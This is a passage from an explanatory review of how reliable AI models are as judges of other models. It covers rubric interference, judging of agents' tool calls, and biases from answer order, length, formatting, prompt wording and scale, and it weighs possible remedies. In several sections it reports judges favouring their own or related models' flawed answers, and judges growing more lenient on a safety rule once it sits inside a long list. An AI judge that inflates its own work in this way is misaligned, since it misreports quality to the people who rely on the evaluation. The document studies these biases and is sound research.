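When the judges had to rule on every item in the list before giving an overall verdict, the overall verdict nearly always followed from the individual ones, so they were not simply losing track of their own verdicts. But the individual verdicts showed a statistically significant shift on between 65% and 79% of the rules, almost always towards leniency, compared with those the judges gave when they saw each rule alone. Many of the largest shifts were on style rules such as "Be concise and conversational", but all six judges also became less likely to find a violation of a safety rule against pursuing objectives that nobody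 had given the model.

This doesn't prove that the verdicts on the full list are wrong, because the study has no human labels to check them against. Some of the growth in inconsistency with list length also occurs simply because more rules give the judge more chances to err. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of rules when it sees them alone would, if those errors were independent, flag at least one of 57 rules on 44% of exchanges. It would then be inconsistent on many of those exchanges even if its verdict on the full list were always right. Rules can also conflict, and a judge that sees "Be thorough but efficient" next to "Be concise and conversational" may have good reason to excuse a long answer.

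Both verdicts on the melatonin answer are defensible, but the same isn't true of another of Liao and colleagues' examples, in which an assistant told a user who felt "a bit buzzed" to take the wheel from a drunker driver. GPT-OSS-120B judged this a violation when it was given only the rule against encouraging illicit behaviour, but when it was given all 57 rules, it judged that the assistant was encouraging safe behaviour.

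When Pan and colleagues compared the two methods against labels, GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy was 82% with one criterion per request and 70% with the whole checklist. However, they built the test from criteria on which judges had disagreed when grading whole checklists, and they took many of the labels from verdicts on single criteria. Both choices favour grading one criterion at a time, so the real difference is probably smaller.

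The grading method can change a benchmark score a great deal. Pan and colleagues had three judges grade the same answers from one small model. When the judges graded a whole checklist at once without explanations, the scores ranged from 55% to 80%. When they graded one criterion at a time and gave a reason for each verdict, the scores ranged from 62% to 74%.

### What made judges more consistent

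Structured prompting helped some judges but not others. When Liao and colleagues required a verdict on every rule, three judges became more consistent, but Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse Glimmer 30B became less consistent. Showing the judges how OpenAI ranks the rules by authority also helped three judges and made the same two worse.

Training worked better. Liao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward Gemma 4 31B when its verdict on the full list matched the one implied by its verdicts on single rules. On new exchanges, its inconsistency fell from 71% to 38%. Verdicts on the full list changed in 36% of cases and those on single rules in only 4%, so the model became more consistent mainly by changing its full-list verdicts, as intended. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) also trained judges to follow their own single-rule verdicts,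 and improved consistency in several model families. Both methods use those verdicts as the standard, so a judge that is too strict on single rules would learn to be too strict on lists.

Clearer rules also helped. Liao and colleagues had Gemma revise the rules while searching for exchanges that the revised rules left ambiguous. With the two best of ten rewrites, Gemma went from inconsistent to consistent on 18% and 21% of all the new exchanges, and from consistent to inconsistent on about 4%. Both rewrites had added rules about which rule takes priority in a conflict and when a rule doesn't apply. But Gemma was the only judge in this test, and OpenAI's ranking had also helped it, so clearer rules might do less for Claude Haiku 5.5.

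### Judging an agent's tool calls

When grading AI agents, the judge often has to check actions as well as text. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), three AI judges and three human annotators assessed 200 runs by coding agents. The AI judges agreed well with people on narrow checks, such as file reading and resource use. They struggled to judge whether the agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action through a long log.

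*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, August 2026) tested judges on tool calls, the requests an agent sends to outside functions such as a contract database. Each of the 3,808 records has a user request, 8 to 19 available tools and a correct sequence of calls. The request comes in easy, medium and hard versions, each meant to be vaguer than the last, but the correct sequence stays the same. The hard versions are vaguer than the medium ones, but about 42% of the medium versions are closer to paraphrases of the easy ones.

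Five models produced tool calls for these requests. Six judges then scored the choice of tools, their arguments, their order and whether they covered the request, giving each 0, ½ or 1. A program scored the same four things by comparing the calls with the correct sequence. The measure of agreement is 100% minus the average gap between judge and program. Averaged over all the judges and models, the results were:

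| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge sees the correct sequence | 89% | 86% | 81% |
| Judge doesn't see it | 90% | 86% | 79% |

Showing judges the correct sequence helped some of them, but it made Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 agree with the program less, mainly because they became too strict about order.

Verma and colleagues report that on hard requests without the correct sequence, all six judges' agreement rates fall between 77% and 82%, a ceiling they attribute mostly to the difficulty of the task. But individual results range from 69% to 85% and depend far more on which model made the calls than on which judge scored them. Agreement averaged 71% on calls by SmolLM3 3B and 84% on calls by Llama 3.3 70B, while each judge's average was between 78% and 80%.

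A simpler explanation for much of this is that the prompt told judges to give full marks by default. If a judge always did so, its agreement with the program would equal the average score the calls deserved, so agreement would be higher on a stronger model's output. When Verma and colleagues changed the default to half marks, agreement rose by 4 to 6 points for the two weakest models and by at most 1 point for the others. The ceiling may therefore partly measure how good the tool calls were rather than how well anyone could judge them.

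### Dividing the work between code and judge

A sensible starting rule is to let code check whatever it can test exactly and give the judge the rest, one criterion at a time. If code finds a failure, the judge can't overrule it, a restriction Wahi (2026) argues for in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* after running systems that review contracts and code. The rule works well for the sentences without an "e", because any sentence containing "tree" fails regardless of the judge's verdict.

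It works less well in Wahi's own contract reviews, where a program compares the passage an AI system extracts with the one a human reviewer flagged. The extraction passes only if the words they share make up at least half of all the different words in the two passages. If the reviewer flagged a clause of 40 different words and the system quoted only the 15 that matter, the overlap is 15/40, or 38%, and a correct extraction fails.

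The program in AgentJudgeBench is also too literal in places. It takes off half the marks for a call with an extra argument, even if the tool accepts that argument. It compares the order of calls position by position, so an agent that makes one harmless lookup before an otherwise perfect sequence can score 0 for order. A human annotator who checked 120 hard records agreed with the program on 93% of scores overall, but on only 83% of argument scores.

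In these cases, the code measures how closely an answer resembles one correct answer, even though the user's requirement allows others. A failed check should be final only if it tests the requirement itself. A word count can settle whether an answer meets "at most 100 words", but it can settle "about 100 words" only after someone sets a tolerance. Better code often solves the problem. A program can check a tool call's arguments against the tool's specification and confirm that each call comes after the ones whose results it needs. For the contracts, code can confirm that the quoted words appear in the document, and the judge can then decide whether they are the relevant ones.

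An overly literal check can also skew which judge looks best. When the judges could see the correct sequence, QwQ-32B agreed most with AgentJudgeBench's program, but GPT-OSS-120B agreed most with the human annotator.

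## Errors caused by order, length, style and prompt wording

Swapping two answers in a judge's prompt, repeating a list, putting headings in bold or rephrasing the instruction doesn't make either answer better. Researchers test for all these influences in much the same way, by changing one, keeping the rest of the prompt fixed, and counting the verdicts that change.

### The order of the answers

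In a demanding version of this test, Zheng and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 opening questions in MT-Bench twice, then had three judges compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 was consistent on 65% of the pairs. It favoured whichever answer came first on another 30%, and whichever came second on 5%. Claude-v1 was consistent on only 24%.

A judge's stated reasons can depend on the order of the answers. In a separate comparison, about business etiquette in Japan, GPT-4 picked the first answer both before and after the two were swapped, and each time its stated reason was that the chosen answer was more detailed.

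Swapping the order of two answers also changes which one is labeled "Assistant A". When Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants, the share of cases in which Claude-v1 gave the same verdict in both orders rose to 56%. Much of its apparent preference for the first position was therefore a preference for the name.

Two numbers summarise a swap test. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes with the order. Position bias is the distance between one half and the first answer's share of wins:

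$$\text{position bias} = \left| P(\text{first answer wins}) - \tfrac{1}{2} \right|$$

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers in both orders. It picks the same winner both times on 80 pairs and whichever answer comes first on the other 20. The first answer wins 80 verdicts from the consistent pairs and 40 from the inconsistent ones, or 60% of all 200, so position bias is 0.10 and the flip rate is 0.20. If the judge had always favoured the first answer on ten of the inconsistent pairs and the second on the other ten, position bias would be 0 and the flip rate would still be 0.20.

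On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues report position bias ranging from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. The exact values are questionable because, without ties, position bias can be at most half the flip rate, and Qwen's flip rate was 0.189. The published values may be twice what the definition gives, or they may count a tie as a failure to win, which would make a judge that calls many ties look biased. Qwen also had the highest flip rate on MT-Bench, so its poor result doesn't depend on the formula.

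The newer test was easier, so these figures don't establish a large improvement since 2023. Most MT-Bench pairs come from two different models, and one is often much better. Even in 2023, GPT-4 was consistent on 98.8% of pairs when it compared GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, and on 67.5% when it compared GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1.

Swapping the order of two answers changes a judge's verdict mostly when the judge can't tell which answer is better. On JudgeBench, where one model wrote both answers, verdicts changed 17% of the time on average, compared with 10% on MT-Bench. GPT-4o-mini's rate on JudgeBench was 38%, triple its rate on MT-Bench, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which nearly always identified the right answer, changed their verdicts only 2% of the time. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test on chatbot answers that contain advertising, eight judges changed their verdicts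 after a swap 31% of the time on average, and the best of them did so 24% of the time.

The direction of the bias has also changed for some judges. *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 comparisons of machine-written summaries in which the order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's choice. Claude picked the summary shown second both times in 794 of them, and the one shown first both times in one.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, calls position bias negligible in five judges, but that test used pairs of identical answers. The judges tested in 2023 also called identical answers a tie every time, but gave inconsistent verdicts on similar ones.

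### Why repeatability proves little

Running a judge repeatedly on the same prompt measures how random its output is. Qwen 3 8B gave the most consistent results of any judge in Norman and colleagues' study, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.992 across repeated runs. Yet swapping the order of the answers changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench pairs and 37% of JudgeBench pairs. At temperature 0, a model given the same prompt mostly repeats the same calculation, including any position bias.

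MiniMax M2.7 had nearly the same flip rate on MT-Bench, 18%, but a position bias of only 0.02, so its flips went in both directions about equally often. It was also less repeatable, with an alpha of 0.89, so some of those flips would probably have happened without a swap. A flip rate is evidence of an order effect only to the extent that it exceeds the rate at which the judge's verdicts change when the same prompt is repeated. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that this second rate varies roughly 40-fold between judges under fixed settings.

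### Length

Zheng and colleagues tested whether AI judges prefer longer answers, using 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then inserted the new list before the original. In one example, the resulting answer about molecular biology explains transcription and translation twice. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the longer version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in two.

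Norman and colleagues instead correlated the difference in the two answers' lengths with the judge's verdict. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, which they take as a sign that length bias has shrunk a great deal.

The near-zero correlation with length is hard to reconcile with the rest of the data. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) note in *JudgeSense* that the human voters on MT-Bench chose the longer answer in about 70% of usable comparisons. A judge that matched 85% of those votes would have to choose the longer answer at least 55% of the time, and probably more. Even an unbiased judge should therefore show some correlation with length, because longer answers are often better. The near-zero result may come from a mismatch between lengths and verdicts in the swapped runs, which would cancel out any real effect.

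Even a sound measurement with one pairwise prompt couldn't show that length bias is solved. A prompt that lists "depth" and "level of detail" among its criteria is more likely to make a judge reward length than one that lists only correctness. Scoring answers one at a time instead of in pairs might also change the result. Norman and colleagues warn against generalising beyond their template.

Soumik's test separates length from quality. It has 50 pairs, each made up of an answer and a version about 2.8 times as long that adds elaboration but no new facts, so the expected verdict is a tie. The score is the share of pairs on which the judge prefers the longer version, minus the share on which it prefers the shorter one. All five judges also appear in Norman and colleagues' study:

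| Judge | Preference for padded answers (Soumik) | Correlation with length (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.004 |

With 50 pairs, the scores for GPT-4o and Claude are too close to zero to show a preference, but Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favoured the longer text. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the longer versions, which may have made the two Gemini judges more likely to choose them. On 25 other pairs, where the shorter answer was the complete answer cut to about 40% of its length, every judge chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. These judges can therefore detect missing content, but some also favour filler.

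### Formatting and tone

Formatting had a larger effect than length in Soumik's tests. The judges compared the same content as plain prose and as markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold text. The share of pairs where markdown won minus the share where plain prose won was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o. These scores average over both orders of the two versions, so position can't explain them.

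The judges would be right to reward markdown if readers find it easier to use. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs preferred the markdown version 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. That gap is wide, although two annotators can't represent readers in general.

The content was equal in this test, but older studies have examined whether style can outweigh accuracy. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes a study by Wu and Aji in which judges preferred eloquent answers to more accurate ones. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) cites similar findings for an authoritative tone. According to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that fake references and rich formatting swayed people as well as AI judges. Agreement with human votes therefore wouldn't reveal the problem.

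Soumik recommends converting all answers to one format before judging. This makes sense for a benchmark of medical or legal advice, but not for slide decks, where layout is part of the work. Telling the judge to reason step by step also reduced the preference for markdown, but only from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude.

### Rewording the instruction

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently a judge grades when its prompt is reworded without changing the meaning. For instance, one prompt has the judge decide whether a response is "understandable", and another whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". Five models judged the same items with an original prompt and four paraphrases. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders, was 0.89 when a model ran the same prompt five times, but averaged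 0.40 across the five wordings.

The fall in kappa overstates the effect of rewording the prompt. On scales with many points, kappa counts a 7 and an 8 as a complete disagreement. On yes/no questions, the original prompt's answer matched the majority answer across the five wordings in 95% of cases, yet kappa was still low, probably because one answer was much more common than the other. The wording also made almost no difference to the judges' correlation with human ratings, which on three datasets was at most 0.02 higher with the best prompt than with the original.

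Rewording can still change which model comes first. Subasic and colleagues ranked four models with each of the five wordings, using 100 items per task. The ranking never changed on one set of open-ended dialogues, but on short factual questions 43% of the models' positions changed between wordings, and the average Kendall's tau was only 0.18. Judges are usually more consistent on factual questions. A likely explanation for this exception is that the four strong models got nearly the same number right, so a few changed verdicts were enough to reorder them.

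Bellibatlu and colleagues measured the effect of wording more carefully by subtracting the judge's own noise. Each judge graded an item twice with one instruction and twice with a reworded one. The effect of rewording is the agreement between repeats minus the agreement between wordings. Across 25 judges, rewording lowered agreement by 18 percentage points when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. The drop was about 6 points when they decided whether a statement was true, 5 when they chose the better of two chat answers, and 3 when they chose the more relevant of two passages. After allowing for the similarity of models from the same company, only the first two drops were clearly above the 2-point threshold that the researchers had set for a meaningful effect.

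Repeating the same prompt provides a necessary baseline for a grader's consistency, but it doesn't show how the grader responds to different wording. Llama 3 8B gave each summary the same coherence rating every time it saw the same instruction, but changed its rating on a third of summaries when the instruction was reworded. Gemini 3.7 Flash's consistency fell by only 6 points with rewording. The paraphrases may not be exactly equivalent, since no independent reviewer checked all the pairs, so some of the changes in rating could reflect real differences in meaning.

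The choice of judge can affect verdicts more than the wording of the prompt. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), a Qwen judge kept 92% of its verdicts on 299 conversations when its prompt changed, while its agreement with other judges ranged from 77% to 90%.

### Changing the scale

Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten models rate about 500 sentences for sentiment and another 500 for toxicity. They combined three prompts with four scales and converted every score to a range from 1 to 7. The prompts ranged from a bare instruction to a long guide with examples. On average, a model's mean score was 0.11 points from the human mean. But changing the scale alone could move a model's mean toxicity score by up to 0.93 points.

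Most of the error came from the scale from −3 to 3, on which model judges rated sentences an average of 0.31 points more toxic than people did. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suspect that the judges treated 0 as "neutral". A harmless sentence should score −3, so a score of 0 puts it halfway up the scale. Long prompts that explained each value reduced the error.

The two finer scales, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100, were slightly closer to the human ratings than the two seven-point scales. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead found the closest agreement on a 0 to 5 scale. Twelve graduate students and six models scored 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The intraclass correlation between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 for 0 to 5, 0.840 for 0 to 100 and 0.805 for 0 to 10. This measure is 1 when the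 scores match exactly and falls if one group is consistently stricter.

This is weak evidence for a universal rule, because the differences are small and the scale from 0 to 10 did best on the 25 MT-Bench items. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so the result doesn't show that fewer steps are better. Vaugrante and Hagendorff didn't test 0 to 5, and the poor results for −3 to 3 lower their average for coarse scales. For ranking models, using the same scale throughout is more important than finding the best one, because a shift that affects every model equally doesn't change their order.

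### What each remedy removes

Grading each pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time, and counting conflicting verdicts as ties removes the advantage of a position. Assigning the order at random takes half as many gradings, and the bias balances out over many items, but each verdict may still depend on the order. A fixed order leaves the bias in both the individual verdicts and the overall result. *Pinned and Still Unstable* acknowledges that its main comparisons always put the reference answer first, so position bias could have shifted every candidate's win rate.

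Judging each pair in both orders, and calling it a tie if the verdict flips, can appear to make a judge worse. On LLMBar, where every pair has a winner, this swapping lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73% to 62% in Soumik's tests. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out that when a verdict flips, the judge is right in one order and wrong in the other. If the scoring gives no credit for ties, calling that pair a tie turns a 50% chance of being right into a certain error. With half credit, most of the loss would disappear. Swapping does not correct for bias from length or formatting, because these are the same in both orders.

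Repeating an evaluation removes only random variation. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a study in which Yagubyan ran each evaluation fifty times with two judges from one provider. Switching between equivalent prompts still changed the majority verdict in a quarter of cases. Varying the wording between runs is more useful. When Subasic and colleagues averaged the scores from five wordings, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.42–0.49 to about 0.55. They didn't test five runs of a single prompt at a higher temperature, so some of the gain may come from averaging more scores.

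A panel of different models removes errors that its members don't share. Averaging three models cut the deviation from human ratings by 35% to 37% in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study. But a panel is worth fewer votes than it has members. If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the panel carries as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten open-weight judges, which made them worth 3.5. Using different model families, prompt styles or training seeds didn't eliminate the shared errors. A panel might therefore balance Llama's taste for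 long answers with a judge that lacks it, but it would probably keep the preference for markdown, which four of Soumik's five judges had. To remove an influence like that, a benchmark has to change the answers before judging or adjust the scores afterwards, as AlpacaEval does for length.

Explicit criteria help most when the judge misinterprets the task. In the toxicity ratings, the longest prompts reduced the average difference between model and human scores from 0.21 to 0.12 points. Explicit criteria helped less with general preferences. In Soumik's tests, asking for scores on five criteria changed agreement with the MT-Bench voters by −1 to +2 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Combining the criteria with step-by-step reasoning and swapping the answer order raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement from 58% to 70%, but the same combination cut Llama's accuracy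 on LLMBar from 67% to 54%.

The order of the grading criteria can also affect which answer a judge ranks first. When Xu and colleagues balanced that order instead of keeping it fixed, the top-ranked answer changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Swapping the answers can't correct for this because the criteria stay in the same order.

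## Favouring answers from the same or a related model

The models tested in a benchmark often include the judge itself or a closely related model. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers more than their quality justifies. It is hard to measure because the judge's own answers may actually be better. For example, a model that chooses its own answer 80% of the time against a much weaker opponent may be judging correctly.

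### Earned and unearned votes

A formula from Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separates the two. It requires an independent standard for which answer is better:

$$\text{bias} = (1 - a)\,w - a\,(1 - r)$$

Here $a$ is the judge's accuracy on the task, meaning the share of questions on which its own answer is actually better. The judge picks its own answer at a rate of $r$ when that answer is better and $w$ when it is worse.

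Suppose $a$ is 0.60, $w$ is 0.35 and $r$ is 0.85. Out of 100 questions, the judge's own answer is better on 60, and the judge picks it on 51 of those. Its answer is worse on the other 40, but the judge still picks it on 14 of them. The judge therefore picks its own answer 65 times instead of 60, a bias of 0.05.

This net figure can be positive even if authorship has no effect on the judge's verdicts. For example, a judge might get one verdict in five wrong, regardless of who wrote the answers. If its own answers are better on 30% of questions, its bias is 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2, or +0.08. If they are better on 70%, its bias is −0.08. Many researchers therefore focus on $w$, the share of its own worse answers that the judge votes for. But $w$ is 0.2 for this judge in both cases, so a positive $w$ doesn't prove self-preference either.

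### Recognition and overconfidence

Early work asked whether models favour their own text because they recognize it. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize news articles, then choose between their own summary and one by another model or a person. The study had no independent measure of quality, but the models' choices were inconsistent with each other. If GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 agreed on which of their summaries were better, the percentages of comparisons in which each chose its own would add up to 100%, but the total was higher for every pair of models.

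GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from others with 73.5% accuracy. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90% after training on examples from 500 articles. Across differently trained versions of these two models, those that were better at recognising their own summaries also tended to favour them more strongly.

Panickssery and colleagues caution that this correlation doesn't prove recognition causes the preference. The training may instead have taught the models to pick their own summary from a pair, and they kept doing so when the question changed from authorship to quality. A separate experiment with no training avoids this problem. The researchers labelled each summary with its source, then swapped the labels. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary that carried their own name. The swap had no clear effect on the other set, or for Llama 2.

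Summaries have no answer key, so Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used mathematics, factual and coding questions instead in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Stronger models chose their own answers more often, and those answers were mostly the better ones. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own mathematics answer and only one of the two answers was right, its own was the right one 97% of the time.

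In the rare cases where Qwen2.5-72B had to judge its own wrong answer against another model's right one, it chose its own 86% of the time. Weaker models generally did this less often. Chen and colleagues call this harmful self-preference and suggest that stronger models are overconfident in their answers. But a judge that repeats its own mistake will reward the same mistake from any model, which is different from favouring an answer because of which model wrote it.

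### Comparing answers of equal quality

If two answers are equally good, neither should get more votes. Yang, Hu and colleagues used this idea in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (April 2026) to test 20 models on 100 general prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25.

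Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones, with each pair shown in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer both times in 74% of pairs. As a baseline, it also compared equally good answers from two other models, one of which the researchers had designated as the target. It chose the target's answer both times in 43% of these pairs. The difference, 31 percentage points, is its self-preference.

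Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant preference. LongCat favoured its own answers the most and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the least, at −23 points. Self-preference was not clearly related to the quality of a model's answers. DeepSeek V3.2 and the earlier DeepSeek V3-0324 both wrote good answers, but V3.2 favoured its own while V3-0324 was close to neutral.

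Yang and colleagues say their baseline removes general preferences for a style, but it doesn't seem to. The choice of target is arbitrary, so the baseline comes to about half of the judge's consistent verdicts. This corrects for judges whose verdicts change with the order of the answers. But if LongCat favours detailed answers from any model, and also writes detailed answers, it will still score as self-preferring. A better baseline would be how often other judges chose LongCat's answer from the same pairs. The result does show that a more capable judge isn't necessarily neutral, but it is less clear how much of the bias depends on authorship.

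### Replacing the judge's wrong answer

Roytburg and colleagues tested more directly whether a judge favours an answer because it wrote it. They took questions on which the judge's answer was worse than an opponent's, and measured how likely the judge was to vote for its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the opponent's, and measured again. If the judge votes wrongly only because the question is hard for it, it should choose the worse answer about as often in both cases. Any extra support for its own answer is evidence of self-preference.

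They applied this control to four earlier experiments, including those of Panickssery and Chen. These are some of the results, where the last column is the difference between the two measurements:

| Judge | Questions | Votes for its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Factual (MMLU) | 65% | +23 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics (MATH500) | 54% | +20 points |
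| Qwen2.5-14B | Mathematics (MATH500) | 36% | −3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Factual (MMLU) | 36% | 0 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Factual (MMLU) | 19% | −13 points |

The 54% for Qwen2.5-72B is lower than the 86% that Chen and colleagues found, probably because the newer study averages the judge's vote probabilities instead of counting final verdicts.

The paper's abstract and body contradict each other on what its most quoted number, 89.6%, measures. According to the abstract, results that remain statistically significant account for 89.6% of the total self-preference. According to the body, that share is due to errors unrelated to authorship. In the results table, the average relative drop across the 50 combinations of judge and dataset outside the news summaries is 89.6%, which supports the body's description.

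Even on that reading, the number understates the importance of self-preference. Across those 50 combinations, judges voted for their own worse answers 39% of the time on average. Much of that is not evidence of bias, since a judge that tossed a coin would do so 50% of the time. The excess that remains matters more. It averages about 5 percentage points, but is around 20 for some of the largest models, and it is statistically significant in 28 of the table's 54 combinations. The estimate for Qwen2.5-72B in mathematics is based on only 20 questions.

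The control also assumes that the two worse answers are about equally bad. A large model's mistakes may be more convincing than a small one's, which would look like self-preference in the large model. Two further tests, one using only replacements from models of similar ability and the other using only replacements with the same wrong answer, gave similar results with more uncertainty.

The assumption is weakest for the news summaries, because the replacements came from Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek V3 and Hermes 3 405B, all much newer than GPT-4. Their summaries may have lost to the opponent's by a smaller margin than GPT-4's did. That could explain why GPT-4 voted for its own worse summaries 18 to 23 points less often than for the replacements. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether GPT-4 favoured itself, even though it seems to overturn the 2024 finding.

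### Rubrics and revisions

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, first posted in April 2026) tested whether models favour their own answers when they score answers one at a time against a written rubric, even if a program could check every criterion. In the study, 12 models both wrote and judged answers. For criteria that an answer had failed, it compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own answers with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models.

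The largest effect was in coding, where each criterion was a test that the program had to pass. GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of its own failures, 20 times the rate for failures by unrelated models (1.9%). It was the most accurate of the 12 judges, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Because it failed only 337 of more than 5,600 tests, these mistakes raised its score by about 2 points. On HealthBench, where verdicts were checked against a majority vote of five models, GPT-5 overrated itself by 4 to 5 points out of 100, relative to how it scored other models. That could change the order of closely matched models.

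To check whether GPT-5's failures are just harder to spot, Pombal and colleagues looked only at tests that both GPT-5 and one other model had failed. GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to pass its own program as the other model's, depending on which model it was compared with. However, two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, so GPT-5's failures may still have been harder to spot. GPT-5 may also have misread a problem the same way when writing the program and when grading it, which would inflate its score even if it didn't recognize its own code.

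*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, June 2026) reports no effect in a related setting. Four inexpensive models wrote drafts that broke a simple instruction, such as "write in capitals". For each of 85 drafts, the researchers produced one edit and confirmed with a program that it would fix the problem. The model that wrote the draft rejected the edit 15.3% of the time, and a model from another family rejected it 20.4% of the time. The difference was −5.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7).

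The two results conflict less than they seem to. Both studies used prompts from IFEval, and on those prompts the rubric study also found little self-preference. The effect was clearly significant for only two of its 12 judges. One of them, Gemma 3 27B, passed 95% of its own failures, compared with 88% of unrelated models' failures. A study of 85 drafts could easily miss a 7-point gap. The large effects came from code, which the revision study didn't test, and from GPT-5 and GPT-oss-120B, which are stronger than any model the revision study used.

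The tasks also differ, because a judge with a rubric has to find the mistake itself, whereas an edit points to it. If self-preference partly comes from missing the same mistake when writing and when judging, showing the model the correction should reduce that preference. The revision study also has a flaw that could hide an effect. Models rejected edits to their own drafts at similar rates, from 14% to 18%, but the comparison models' rates ranged from 9% to 44%. The model that wrote the draft would look open to correction if the comparison model rejected many edits.

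### Relatives and students

Judges can also favour other models from the same family, which often share training data and methods. In the coding test, GPT-5 passed failed answers from GPT-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, 12 times as often as those from unrelated models. GPT-oss-120B passed GPT-5's failed answers 9 times as often as those from unrelated models, but its own only 6 times as often. If it were just favouring itself most and its relatives second, the ratio for its own answers would be higher, so some of the family effect is probably because GPT-5's mistakes are hard to spot.

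Most of the family effects on IFEval were small. Roytburg and colleagues also found that their results barely changed when they excluded replacement answers written by models from the judge's own family. If judges had strongly favoured other models in their family, removing those answers from the control should have noticeably increased the measured self-preference.

A model can also resemble a judge because it learned from the judge's output. Developers commonly use a strong model to write training examples for a weaker one, the student. If the same strong model then judges the student, it may reward habits the student learned from it. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gave this problem its name, and its definition includes cases where the judge is related to the model that wrote the training data.

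They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of two base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The students then competed in pairs, with the models that had taught them as judges. Let $W(i,j)$ be the win rate of the student of model $i$ when model $j$ judges, and $\bar{W}_i$ the average of that student's win rates under the two judges. The leakage score is

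$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W(i,i) - \bar{W}_i}{\bar{W}_i} + \frac{W(j,j) - \bar{W}_j}{\bar{W}_j}\right)$$

If each student wins 60% of comparisons under its own teacher and 40% under the other's, the score is 20%. These are the averages over two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
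| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that leakage is widespread, but every large score involves Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may favour similar answers and Gemini different ones, in which case swapping GPT-4o and Llama as judges would change little. The score can't show which judge in a pair is responsible or which is closer to human opinion, but it does show that the winner can depend on which model wrote the training data.

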